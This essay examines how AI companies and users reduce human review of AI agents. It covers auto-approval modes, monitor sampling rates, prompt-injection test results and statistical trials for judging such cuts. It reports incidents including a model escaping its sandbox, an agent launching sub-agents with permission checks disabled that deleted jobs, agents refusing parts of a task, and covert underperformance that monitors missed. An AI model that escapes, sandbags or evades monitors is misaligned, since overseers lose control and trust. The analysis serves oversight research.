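There is less evidence for the other Claude apps. Anthropic says its data are specific to Claude Code, although it used the findings to strengthen auto mode in all its products. Yan's participants, who supervised email and travel bookings, blocked more than half of the unrequested actions. These participants are probably more like the apps' users than the testers were.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

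OpenAI released a similar mode for Codex in April 2026. Codex normally works inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer where it can edit certain files and run commands without asking. It needs approval to do anything outside the sandbox, such as connect to the internet. In Auto-review mode, a separate agent gives or refuses that approval. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes this as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the limits on the main agent stay the same. Claude Code's change went further, since it also ended approval for edits inside the project.

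*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval in either mode. The automated reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer alternative in four of those seven cases and stopped to ask the user in three. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times, so auto-review reduced interruptions by more than 99%.

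In OpenAI's safety tests, the reviewer caught 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions, and 99.3% of certain prompt injection attacks, which hide instructions in material that the agent reads. OpenAI gives no catch rate for people on the same cases, so these tests can't show whether the reviewer does better than the users it replaces. The 99.1% approval rate on real requests doesn't show this either, because OpenAI measured it on requests that users had approved. That rate shows that the reviewer seldom blocks ordinary work, but not how often it stops an action that a user would have refused.

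Anthropic commissioned an outside test of both companies' products from Trajectory Labs, which tried 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Most of the Claude models' resistance came from the models themselves, since only 0.09% of attempts succeeded with no classifier. Auto-review made a larger difference to GPT-5.6 Sol, where 19.03% of attempts succeeded without it. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review soon afterwards, so the 5.83% figure may be out of date.

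The software developer Willison (2026) accepted that asking people to click "OK" every few steps doesn't make them behave safely, but wanted more independent confirmation of the prompt injection results.

Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI write that Auto-review does not guarantee security, and that companies should not rely on it to protect them from a model that strategically hides its intentions. A bored user approving commands wouldn't offer much protection from such a model either. But removing the user makes other safeguards more important, and OpenAI recommends additional monitoring.

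### Amazon's case against approving everything

Amazon also rejects routine approval, but it trusts an AI model less as the replacement. Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, argued in June 2026 that people who approve agents' actions start by doing a good job, then an okay job, "and pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job", according to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*. His main example was hospital staff who grow used to false alarms. He wants companies to hold the person who deployed an agent responsible for what it does, even if that person didn't approve each step.

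AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems*, which summarizes a more detailed version that the company sent to NIST, the US standards agency, argues that if people must approve everything, approval becomes reflexive and liability shifts to "humans who have been placed in a position to fail". The complaint is fair, because a company can require sign-off from people it knows have no time to think, and then blame them. But shifting the blame to the person who deployed the agent doesn't by itself stop a dangerous command.

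AWS would first set fixed limits, outside the AI model, on which tools and data an agent can reach. These limits don't depend on a person's attention or a classifier's judgment. People would still decide on high-consequence actions, such as changing valuable production data, starting financial transactions or sending sensitive information outside the company. Anthropic's default mode for coding leaves those decisions to the classifier unless the user switches modes or has written a rule that covers them.

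AWS would gradually give agents more freedom, one type of operation at a time. The company would record what the agent recommended, what the person decided and what happened. If the record stayed good, people would move from approving actions beforehand to reviewing them afterwards, and might eventually stop reviewing them. Human checks would resume if the evidence warranted it but, unlike the US track waiver, AWS doesn't specify a threshold that would trigger this automatically.

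This plan depends on people actually judging each request while the company collects its evidence. If they approve 97% of requests by reflex, the agent will appear to match human judgment almost perfectly, however badly it behaves. Records of outcomes can correct this, but serious harm may be so rare that a bad agent looks safe for months.

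## What pushes AI laboratories to relax human review of their own models?

AI companies also run coding agents on their own systems, where a hidden flaw could end up in the next model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes how a model with harmful aims could plant security holes in the company's code or tamper with training data. Anthropic considers serious harm of this kind very unlikely if models are weak and people review their work heavily, but highly plausible if models do senior technical work with very little human oversight, though this also depends on the models' aims and on how well the company monitors them. Human review is therefore part of the company's case that its own use of AI is safe.

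### What the companies promise to review

Anthropic's clearest promise is that a person must review every code change before it enters the company's shared codebases. Claude also reviews changes but can't block them, so its monitoring supplements the human check. The rule covers most of the code Anthropic uses directly to build its models but only some of its research code, because researchers don't always add their code to the shared codebases.

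People see far less of agents' intermediate steps. In February an AI supervisor examined at least 10% of the code edits and commands that agents produced for more than 90% of employees. It raised about 10,000 flags a week. A second model removed common false alarms, and software summarized the rest. A researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week, or one for every 500 original flags.

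By August the system was sending researchers about 50 transcripts a week, according to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The share of activity that the monitors examined varied greatly.

| Internal activity | Share examined |
|---|---|
| Reasoning by agents in common tools (output only) | All |
| Other reasoning that involves tool use (output only) | 5% |
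| Consequential actions by common coding agents | 25% |
| Other activity that involves tool use | 0.2% |
| Everything else | 0.02%, inconsistently |

Suppose a monitor samples actions at random and an agent takes ten harmful ones. At the 25% rate, there is a 94% chance that the monitor examines at least one of them. At 0.2%, the chance is about 2%. The chances of catching a problem are somewhat higher if the monitor also reads an agent's earlier actions, as the February supervisor did, because a later sample can then reveal an earlier problem.

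OpenAI concentrates human review on the points where a model moves into wider use. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes three stages: research, use by staff and public release. A model must pass a review before each move to the next stage. During research, the company relies more on automatic controls. Training runs have no live internet access, and a job stops automatically if a monitor detects that the model has reached the internet, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026). A central system can also cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

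In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring companies to document safety before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. The long-term aim is a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument about a system's risks. Several senior managers should review the document, and each should be able to veto the run, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026). Training should also pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. This would prevent a run from continuing through inattention, but someone could still acknowledge an alert without investigating it.

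In 2025, Google DeepMind extended its safety case reviews to large internal rollouts of models that reach certain capability thresholds, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. It has also built a prototype that monitors coding agents and sends suspicious findings to people. By June 2026, the prototype had analyzed about a million tasks, according to Fortune (2026). If only one task in 1,000 looked suspicious, people would have had about 1,000 cases to read.

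The companies can change most of these arrangements themselves. Anthropic's safety policy used to list specific required controls, but the company found the lists "overly rigid" and moved away from them. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August report. Google DeepMind revised its safety framework in April 2026. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, frontierrisk found that the new version still relied on internal judgment, with limited outside accountability.

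### Does any law require the review?

The EU AI Act's duty of human oversight barely applies to AI laboratories' review of their own models. Article 14 requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. The article doesn't specify how often anyone must check. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. That rule has exemptions for police and border authorities.

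The EU has also postponed these duties. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment moved them to December 2, 2027, for listed uses such as hiring, education and policing, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as machinery.

Writing code and running experiments inside an AI company are not on the list of high-risk uses. The Act also generally exempts research and development done before a product reaches the market. A laboratory would come under Article 14 if it used a model to screen job applicants, for example, but not simply because an agent edited its training code. Separate EU rules require developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but the developers decide how much human review that takes.

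California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that covers catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also regularly send the state a summary of their internal risk assessments. The law doesn't require human review, but a company that promises it in its framework must keep that promise. The company can still change the promise if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

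OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) with the California law and the EU's code of practice in mind. According to that document, a separate Preparedness Framework covers OpenAI's wider safety practices, some of which go beyond what the law requires. A promise of human review that appears only in the Preparedness Framework may have less legal force.

Human review of internal code and training runs is mostly a check that companies impose on themselves. Uber's two-person rule for its test cars was also self-imposed.

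### More code than people can read

The best record of what happens to human review when AI writes most of the code comes from an ordinary software company. In June 2025 its technology chief set engineers a goal of using AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there. By April 2026 the company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests but had only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them.

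| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An AI review | 19% | 84% |

He and colleagues concluded that AI review had replaced part of the human review. Late in the study, the company also began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval.

The total amount of human review still grew. If these shares cover the same period as the growth in volume, then for every 100 pull requests the company used to produce, it now produced 310. People had reviewed 89 of the original 100 and now reviewed about 211 of the 310. The number that no person reviewed rose ninefold, from 11 to about 99, but a manager could still truthfully report that people were reviewing more code than ever.

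The quality measures available to He and colleagues were reassuring. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature. These measures would probably reveal a sudden collapse in quality, but they would miss defects that nobody had noticed, and they don't show whether the code was becoming harder to maintain. The company sells customer-support software, so its experience is also weak evidence about a rare, deliberate flaw in the code that trains an AI model.

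Anthropic faces a larger increase in the volume of code to review. Its June 2026 report, *When AI builds itself*, says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added in May, and that the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. If the number of reviewers has grown only as fast as the number of engineers, an engineer who spent five hours a week reviewing colleagues' code in 2024 would now need 40 hours a week to read everything at the same pace. Lines of code are a crude measure, as Anthropic concedes, and some generated code needs little attention. Even so, the company calls human code review "a new bottleneck".

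Anthropic also reports that, in a retrospective test, having Claude review every code change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. This is a good argument for adding AI review but not evidence for dropping human review, because the test covered only bugs that had reached users. If people had reviewed those changes, the test included only bugs they had missed. It doesn't measure how many of the bugs people catch would get past Claude.

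### Speed, competition and scarce reviewers

The faster AI does research, the more research a laboratory forgoes while it waits for a person. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, a group of Claude agents studied how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the share they closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing.

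A person who reviewed the agents' work ten times as fast as they produced it would still need 80 hours, about as long as the two researchers together would have spent on the problem in a normal week. Full review would therefore use up much of the human time the agents were supposed to save.

People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, so they could check just the final score. This takes very little time but can miss a lot. For example, the agents' result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models, which the score alone would not have shown.

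The evidence on competition is less direct. Anthropic writes that, without global coordination, companies will have to make difficult safety decisions under competitive pressure, and that whoever continues while others pause "could inherit the lead". It was discussing a pause in AI development, but the same reasoning applies to anything that slows a company down, including code review. A company that delays a model by a month for careful review gives that month to any rival with lighter review. This incentive is plausible, but it doesn't show that any laboratory has cut human review because of a competitor.

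Expert reviewers are also scarce. After security incidents in 2026, Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practices. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on August 31, reports that most of this training had resumed with a new classifier monitoring it. Some environments remained paused pending human review, and others pending an updated classifier. A company in this position has a reason to prefer the classifier, because it can monitor many environments at once while a person reviews them one by one.

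### Pauses, incidents and outside assessors

Safety incidents can also push laboratories toward more caution. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. The pause covered the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access.

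The pauses show that a developer can lose weeks of work on its most valuable project after a serious incident. This gives it better incentives than the hypothetical company that paid for only a quarter of the damage from its accidents. But OpenAI chose to pause, and a company facing closer competition might not.

The incidents also led mainly to more automated monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced wider monitoring of its models' reasoning, and Anthropic extended its own monitoring to most internal use of its frontier agents. This is unsurprising, because the activity that caused trouble had often gone largely unwatched. According to the August commentary, the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" all happened where its monitor examined 0.2% of activity.

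In another case, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off. Anthropic found out because one of them deleted a large number of jobs. The company thinks that agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

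A monitor can also be off without anyone noticing, as at St Charles Hospital. For eleven months, a setting at Anthropic disabled the filters that should have blocked dangerous biology requests from outside contractors. It also stopped the system from logging what the filters would have flagged, so none of it reached a reviewer, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic later used another model to search the saved conversations and found no evidence of concerning misuse.

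Human review did better in one smaller case. Agents at Anthropic refused to do parts of a task, and nobody noticed until a manual review three days later, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

Politicians have used the incidents to press the companies. US Representative Greg Casar wrote to Anthropic that its earliest break-in to an outside system, in April 2026, had gone undetected for about three months. He added that the company began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Casar saw nothing to suggest that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. This criticism of the monitors is fair, but no human reviewer at the company had caught the incidents either.

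Outside assessors may be a steadier influence because their influence doesn't depend on something going wrong. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's February report and agreed that the risk was low, but found the evidence Anthropic had presented inadequate (METR, 2026). In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff now had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups, including METR.

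This access has already led to some public disagreement. In November METR wrote that Anthropic's August report had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. A company that knows outsiders can contradict it has a reason to describe its human review accurately. But the assessors examine the company's safety claims, and they don't replace the engineers who read each code change. The assessors also depend on the company for access, whereas the Federal Aviation Administration has legal powers over Boeing.

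Legal penalties are a weaker deterrent. California can fine a large developer, defined as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, up to $1 million for each violation of its AI law. One maximum fine is therefore less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. A lawsuit over serious harm could cost far more, but it would probably come long after the decision to cut a review, and the plaintiffs would have to show that the missing review mattered.

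### What the companies concede about their monitors

In tests, Anthropic's February supervisor caught 91% of 187 artificial attacks, and it did better on three smaller sets. But the company did not test the model that then removes false alarms, or the whole process. That model could discard a real attack that the supervisor had flagged, so the share of attacks that would reach a person could be lower than 91%. The supervisor also examined only a sample of what agents did.

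A METR employee spent three weeks in February and March trying to defeat Anthropic's monitoring and found several new weaknesses, some of which the company has since fixed. According to the August commentary, Anthropic acknowledges that there are simple ways to disable the monitoring but describes them only in an unpublished version of its report.

Newer tools that translate a model's internal activity into text may eventually help. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey wrote that these tools were becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic already uses. Anthropic's interpretability team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its monitors had mostly missed covert underperformance by one of its models.

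These admissions would be a stronger argument for human review if the companies trusted their reviewers more. Anthropic wrote in February that its employees' review of agents' commands seemed weak against even simple attempts to make a malicious command look relevant to the task. It thought this was probably because almost none of the commands were malicious, so employees had little reason to be careful. Most users had also set their agents to make code changes and run simple commands without asking. Anthropic had put only modest effort into testing how reliably employees report bad behavior, and was not confident that they would report every important kind.

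### How well the earlier cases fit

AI companies face much the same pressure as Boeing and Meta. Human review costs more and causes more delay as output grows, and the existing check is often so weak that dropping it seems to lose little.

American track inspectors had to make two visits a week, so anyone could see when the number fell to one. Most human review at AI laboratories has no such quota, and no rule sets how many agent transcripts a person must read. If agents do ten times as much work and people still read 50 transcripts a week, the share under human review falls by 90% without anyone deciding to cut it, and a regulator would find no waiver request or policy change.

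Anthropic's code review is an exception, because its rule covers every change to the shared codebases. The company could still follow that rule while its reviewers read less and less of each change. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, about half of all pull requests received a human approval with no comment, both before and after the increase in AI-written code. Some of those approvals were surely careful, but it's impossible to tell which from the records.

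Full human review of agents' activity may also be impossible, because nobody can read everything that thousands of agents do. Full review was always possible for track inspection and mammograms. The comparison between adding a monitor to a full human check and replacing that check therefore only partly applies to agents, since there may be no full check to add a monitor to.

But companies choose how much work to give their agents. Full review is impossible only at the volume they have chosen, and the 2026 pauses show that they can reduce that volume for a while. A company that says people can't keep up is therefore choosing more output over more review. That may often be the right choice, such as when an agent fixes hundreds of minor bugs that nobody would otherwise have fixed. It is harder to defend for changes to the code that trains or monitors the next model, where the company could insist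 on slower work and careful human review.

The third difference is that an AI model may respond to being watched, whereas a crosstie rots at the same rate whether or not anyone measures it. A model can reason about whether it is in a test, and training can teach it to produce whatever a monitor accepts. Anthropic says it avoided training Claude directly to look good to its monitors, and it modified its new training classifier to avoid encouraging evasion. If such precautions fail, a monitor that did well in last year's tests could miss much more this year, and the absence of alerts would mislead the people relying on it.

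The earlier cases had a milder version of this problem, since mechanics may take more care when an auditor is watching. A model can also learn to satisfy a human reviewer, so the problem isn't always a reason to prefer people over monitors. But it makes evidence about a monitor go out of date faster than evidence about a track geometry system, because each new model may behave differently.

### Cuts that have happened and cuts that companies expect

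The clearest documented reduction was at the software company, where the share of pull requests with any human review fell by 21 percentage points. AI companies have also reduced human approval of individual commands, as with Claude Code's auto mode, and by February many Anthropic staff had stopped approving commands individually.

More formal reviews appear to have increased. The number of agent transcripts that Anthropic's researchers read in full seems to have risen from about 20 a week in February to about 50 in August. OpenAI added reviews and proposed vetoes over training runs. None of the three companies' accounts describes a decision to end human review of shared code or of a model's move into wider use.

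In February, Anthropic wrote that Claude did not commonly carry out any critical part of the company's research without frequent human participation and review. Anthropic considered this one weak reason to think that a model could not secretly hold back the company's safety research, and expected it to become weaker as the company built more automated research agents. In June, it predicted that once Claude's code was as good as people's, people would stop writing code and only review it, and that review would slow AI development if they couldn't keep up.

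Those are forecasts, and Anthropic could respond to the bottleneck by hiring reviewers or slowing its agents. Its June account includes the growth in code per engineer but not the share of changes that a human reviewer commented on. At the software company, that share fell from 39% to 21%.

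## How can a proposed cut be tested before and after it is made?

Anyone judging a proposed cut should gather some of the evidence before the cut is made, because that evidence is hard to collect once the full check has ended. Much the same sequence of tests works for a railroad, a hospital ward or an AI company.

As a hypothetical example, a software company's AI agents write 50,000 code changes a year, about 1,000 a week. The company's own rule requires a person to review every change before it goes into the product. The company proposes using an AI monitor to check every change and having people review only one in ten, chosen at random. At 20 minutes a review, this would save about 300 of the 333 hours people now spend on reviews each week.

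### List what the check does and what the monitor can't see

A rule usually describes only part of what a check does, so the company has to ask the people who do the check what else it does. *Organisational change and major accident hazards*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive for industries such as chemicals and rail, calls this mapping. The employer lists everyone the change affects and every task they do, including paperwork and emergency duties, then looks for tasks that nobody would do afterwards. The guidance warns that unwritten knowledge is easy to lose. It describes a 1992 fire at a chemical plant in Castleford, England, that killed five employees while a vessel was being cleaned. A recent reorganization had left inexperienced team leaders, under an overworked manager, to organize the job.

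A list that includes only emergencies can leave out most of what a check leads to. *Recent Evidence on Factors and Potential Interventions Affecting Patient Sleep* describes a study of night checks on 354 children in stable condition on a surgical service. Only 1.4% went to intensive care and 0.9% had unplanned surgery, and the review suggests that routine night checks were of limited use. But the checks led staff to intervene with 58% of the children, usually by giving medication.

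At the software company, reviewers might also teach newcomers how the code works and know it well enough to repair it at night. The company should mark which of these functions the monitor can perform. Suppose 500 changes a year contain a serious flaw, and the monitor can detect at most 400 of them. The flaws in the other 100 depend on facts outside the code, such as a promise to a customer about where its data will be stored.

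### Measure how much people miss now

The company needs a seeded test to measure reviewers' miss rate, because nobody counts the flaws they miss in ordinary work. Suppose it plants 200 flaws in that work over 20 weeks, including 160 of kinds the monitor can detect, and stops each one before it goes live. Reviewers catch 120, or 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 53% to 67%. Their usual catch rate may be lower, because planting ten flaws a week doubles the number they come across, and people find common targets more easily.

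Other institutions have to adapt the test. A hospital can't make a patient stop breathing, but it can run a drill, or switch off the camera in an empty room and time how long staff take to notice. A railroad can send a second team over the same track soon after the first and compare what the two teams find.

A checker that passes every test may still miss some real hazards. If its true miss rate is *p*, the chance that it catches all of *n* independent test hazards is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest miss rate reasonably compatible with a clean record, we set that chance to 5%:

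(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

If 300 tests produce no misses, we can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 1%. A single miss in 300 raises that limit to about 1.6%.

Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb from a major blood vessel injury. Depending on the size of the series, the true rate could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100.

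The 1% limit also holds only for hazards like the ones in the test. If the company plants 300 ordinary security holes and the monitor catches them all, the company still doesn't know whether the monitor would catch the broken promises to customers. If the 300 are ten flaws in thirty versions each, the evidence is closer to ten tests, and ten clean tests are compatible with a miss rate of 26%. An agent that wanted to hide a flaw would look for whatever the monitor misses, so the company should pay people to try to defeat the monitor as well as measuring its average miss rate.

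### Run the monitor alongside the full check

The company can now run the monitor while people keep reviewing everything. Reviewers should record their verdict before they see the monitor's output, to limit automation bias. The trial also needs new cases. *Let Sleeping Patients Lie, avoiding unnecessary overnight vitals monitoring* describes an algorithm that predicts which hospital patients will stay stable overnight. Its developers tested it on past records and then on new patients, and it did about equally well on both.

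Suppose the monitor catches 75% of flaws of the kind it can detect, and its misses are unrelated to the reviewers' misses. Suppose also that, among flaws that get past every check, one in 80 of the detectable kind causes a serious incident, compared with six in 80 of the undetectable kind. A typical year would look like this.

| Arrangement | Missed, of the 400 the monitor can detect | Missed, of the 100 it can't | Missed in all | Serious incidents |
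|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full review, no monitor | 160 | 40 | 200 | 5.0 |
| Full review and the monitor | 40 | 40 | 80 | 3.5 |
| One in ten and the monitor | 94 | 94 | 188 | 8.2 |

The proposal misses slightly fewer flaws than the old arrangement but causes 64% more incidents, because the flaws it misses are worse on average. A company that compared only the total number of missed flaws would approve it.

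The trial also shows how many of the flaws that the monitor misses are missed by reviewers too. If reviewers missed 80 of the 100 detectable flaws that the monitor misses, instead of 40, then full review with the monitor would miss 120 flaws a year instead of 80. Keeping full review would still be better than making the cut, but by a smaller margin.

### Compare full and reduced checks side by side

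Running the monitor alongside the full human check can't show how people behave after the cut. The few remaining reviewers may take more care or become less familiar with the code. To find out, the company can randomly assign its teams to the three arrangements in the table. Unlike the Swedish breast screening trial, this trial would include a group with both the monitor and the full human check.

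American hospitals have tested a relaxed safety rule in a randomized trial. The council that accredits medical training limits trainee doctors' hours, and in 2011 it capped first-year doctors' shifts at 16 hours. *Development of the individualised Comparative Effectiveness of Models Optimizing Patient Safety* (Shea, Silber and colleagues, 2018) describes a trial that randomly assigned 63 training programs either to keep the rules or to work for a year under a waiver that allowed longer shifts. The trial excluded New York, where state law set the limits and the waiver didn't apply. It also excluded programs whose hospitals had so few trainees that the trainees' schedules could hardly affect patients. A trial there would have found no difference even if longer shifts were dangerous.

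A control group is worth the effort because outcomes can change for reasons unrelated to the cut. *The impact of shortening shifts of physicians during their residency on patients* pooled 25 studies and linked shorter shifts to about 11% lower odds of death within 30 days. The two randomized trials among them found no significant effect. Outside surgery, the link also disappeared when the reviewers excluded studies covering more than five years, perhaps because death rates were already falling for other reasons.

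The waiver trial was a non-inferiority trial, designed to test whether a new arrangement is worse than the old one by more than a margin set in advance. The researchers expected about 11% of patients to die within 30 days and chose a margin of 1 percentage point, or one extra death per 100 patients. A critic could reasonably call that margin too generous. The programs with the waiver met it for deaths but didn't meet the criterion for readmissions within 30 days or for long stays.

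In its draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), the European Medicines Agency (EMA) warns against choosing a margin just because a trial of feasible size could meet it. It also doesn't allow a looser margin in return for undemonstrated benefits. Under that rule, a railroad couldn't justify a looser margin on derailments because it expected fewer injuries among inspectors. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins* gives a medical example. Manufacturers designed dissolving heart scaffolds partly to avoid rare late blood clots, but expected advantages over ordinary stents turned out to be absent or reversed.

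Careless work makes a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether something new is no worse than what it replaces, easier to pass. It hides the harm, just as it tends to hide the benefit in a trial meant to show that something new is better. When 10% of participants switch to the other group's treatment, the chance of wrongly declaring a treatment non-inferior can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%, according to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*. Several railroads had permission to inspect less often during their test programs but kept up the full schedule, which is an extreme version of the same problem.

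Suppose the software company plants 500 flaws in each group, in the same mix as before, sets a margin of 5 percentage points, and gets results that match the table. Teams with one-in-ten review miss 37.6% of the flaws and teams with the old arrangement miss 40%. The confidence interval for the difference runs from 8.4 points better to 3.6 points worse, so the proposal passes. Full review combined with the monitor misses 16%, so the proposal is about 22 points worse by that comparison and fails. It also fails against the old arrangement on the flaws the monitor can't detect, missing 94% of them instead of 40%. The company therefore has to choose the comparison and the categories before it sees the results.

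Later cuts should also be compared with the same baseline as the first. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* (Axelsson, 2025) describes "biocreep", in which each new treatment is acceptably close to the last one but the treatments get steadily worse. If a company makes four cuts and each raises the number of missed flaws by 20%, that number roughly doubles.

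### Why accident counts are slow, and what to measure instead

Suppose the company makes the cut and waits to see whether incidents rise above the five a year it expected under the old arrangement. If incidents happen independently, the chance of exactly *k* in a year at the old rate is e⁻⁵ × 5ᵏ / *k*!, which adds up to about 13% for eight or more. So even if the cut has changed nothing, roughly one year in eight will have at least eight incidents.

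The opposite error, missing a real increase, is more likely. If the cut has raised the average to 8.2 incidents a year, about 43% of years will still have seven or fewer. To have a roughly 80% chance of detecting the increase, with about a 5% risk of a false alarm, the company would have to count incidents for about four years. By then the cut would have caused about 13 extra incidents. An event that happens once a decade, such as a fatal derailment on one route, is too rare to use as a test.

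Measuring earlier steps in the chain of events leading to harm gives an answer sooner. HSE recommends measuring how well an organization is controlling its risks, such as by tracking overtime or maintenance backlogs, and starting before the change to have a baseline. A railroad could estimate how long a failed crosstie stays in the track before somebody finds it. A ward could record how long each patient goes without an in-person visit, and the software company could keep planting flaws.

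But the link between such a measure and real harm is an assumption, and people can game the measure. If a manager's bonus depends on the share of planted flaws caught, the planted flaws will probably get easier, or someone will warn the reviewers. An outside team should choose the flaws, keep them secret and base new ones on recent incidents. If only large changes get a human review, developers or agents can split them into small ones. Randomly choosing whether to review a change after it arrives is safer. ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), an international standard for factory inspection, also relies on random choice when it lets inspectors skip whole batches.

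Some measures mislead even when nobody cheats. Reviewers will report fewer flaws after the cut because they are reading a tenth as much. A dashboard built from the monitor's categories would show misses falling from 160 to 94 but omit the misses outside those categories, which rose from 40 to 94. Careful audits of unreviewed changes can find kinds of flaws that nobody thought to plant, but they measure the rate of flaws poorly because 1,000 audited changes would contain only about four flaws.

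### Set a trigger and keep the means to use it

The US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989) allows a supplier to move to reduced inspection after at least ten batches in a row have passed, if the samples contained few enough defects and production is steady. One rejected batch restores normal inspection.

The military standard applies these rules to each class of defect separately, so a good record on scratches can't make up for a bad one on cracks. ISO likewise treats each production process separately. By analogy, the software company should go back to full review whenever it changes the model behind its agents, because the old record describes a different process. The military standard also warns that its plans don't suit defects measured in parts per million, so a company shouldn't rely on this kind of sampling for very rare catastrophic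 flaws.

As a reversion trigger, the software company could plant 40 flaws a month, all of kinds the monitor can detect, and restore full review if the monitor catches fewer than 25. A monitor that still works as expected would catch about 30 a month and would set off the trigger by chance about once every three years. If the monitor's catch rate had dropped to 50%, the trigger would have a 92% chance of going off in any given month. Planted flaws of these kinds can't reveal a rise in flaws the monitor can't detect, so those need a separate trigger. For example, the company could restore full review if a real flaw of that sort turns up in a change no person reviewed.

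Restoring full review also requires enough staff, since it takes nine or ten full-time reviewers and one-in-ten review takes one. HSE advises employers not to cut staff until the necessary safety measures are in place, and to plan further reviews of the change six months to a year later because the effects can be slow to appear. It also tells them to be ready to reverse a decision "however uncomfortable this might be". An employer that contracts out safety-critical work should keep enough expertise to judge its quality, and the same advice seems sensible for work handed to a machine.

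Unlike most hospitals, a software company can reduce the amount of work to be checked. If it keeps three reviewers who can together read about 300 changes a week, it can restore full review the same day by limiting its agents to 300 changes a week. This would be expensive, but a company that won't consider it doesn't really have a reversion trigger.

### Who has to prove what

Whether a trial result supports a cut can depend on the burden of proof. Najafi and colleagues (2022) tested an algorithm that predicted which patients were likely to have normal vital signs overnight, so that hospital doctors could cancel their night checks. The trial covered 1,930 admissions, and the algorithm correctly predicted 84% of normal readings but only 70% of abnormal ones, according to NEJM Journal Watch. Scaletta, a hospital doctor who summarized the trial, reports that patients in the algorithm group had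 about 23 minutes more opportunity to sleep. Forty-nine of them went to intensive care, compared with 47 in the other group, and two needed an emergency resuscitation team, compared with nine.

The hospital would fail if it had to show that fewer patients went to intensive care. It would pass if it had to show only that there was no statistically significant increase, but so would almost any small trial. It would fail if it had to rule out an increase of more than 20%, because the figures are compatible with anything from about 30% fewer transfers to 50% more. This last standard seems the most reasonable for a safety check, because it requires evidence without requiring an improvement from a change that may be meant to save time or let patients sleep.

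Some British safety law has put the burden of proof on the operator. Railway operators' safety cases had to cover organizational changes as well as new equipment, and the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) had to accept the revisions. Nuclear operators needed agreement before their most significant changes, and had to show that they would control the risks during and after the change. HSE's guidance dates from 2003 and the details have since changed, but the approach still suits a cut that would be hard to reverse.

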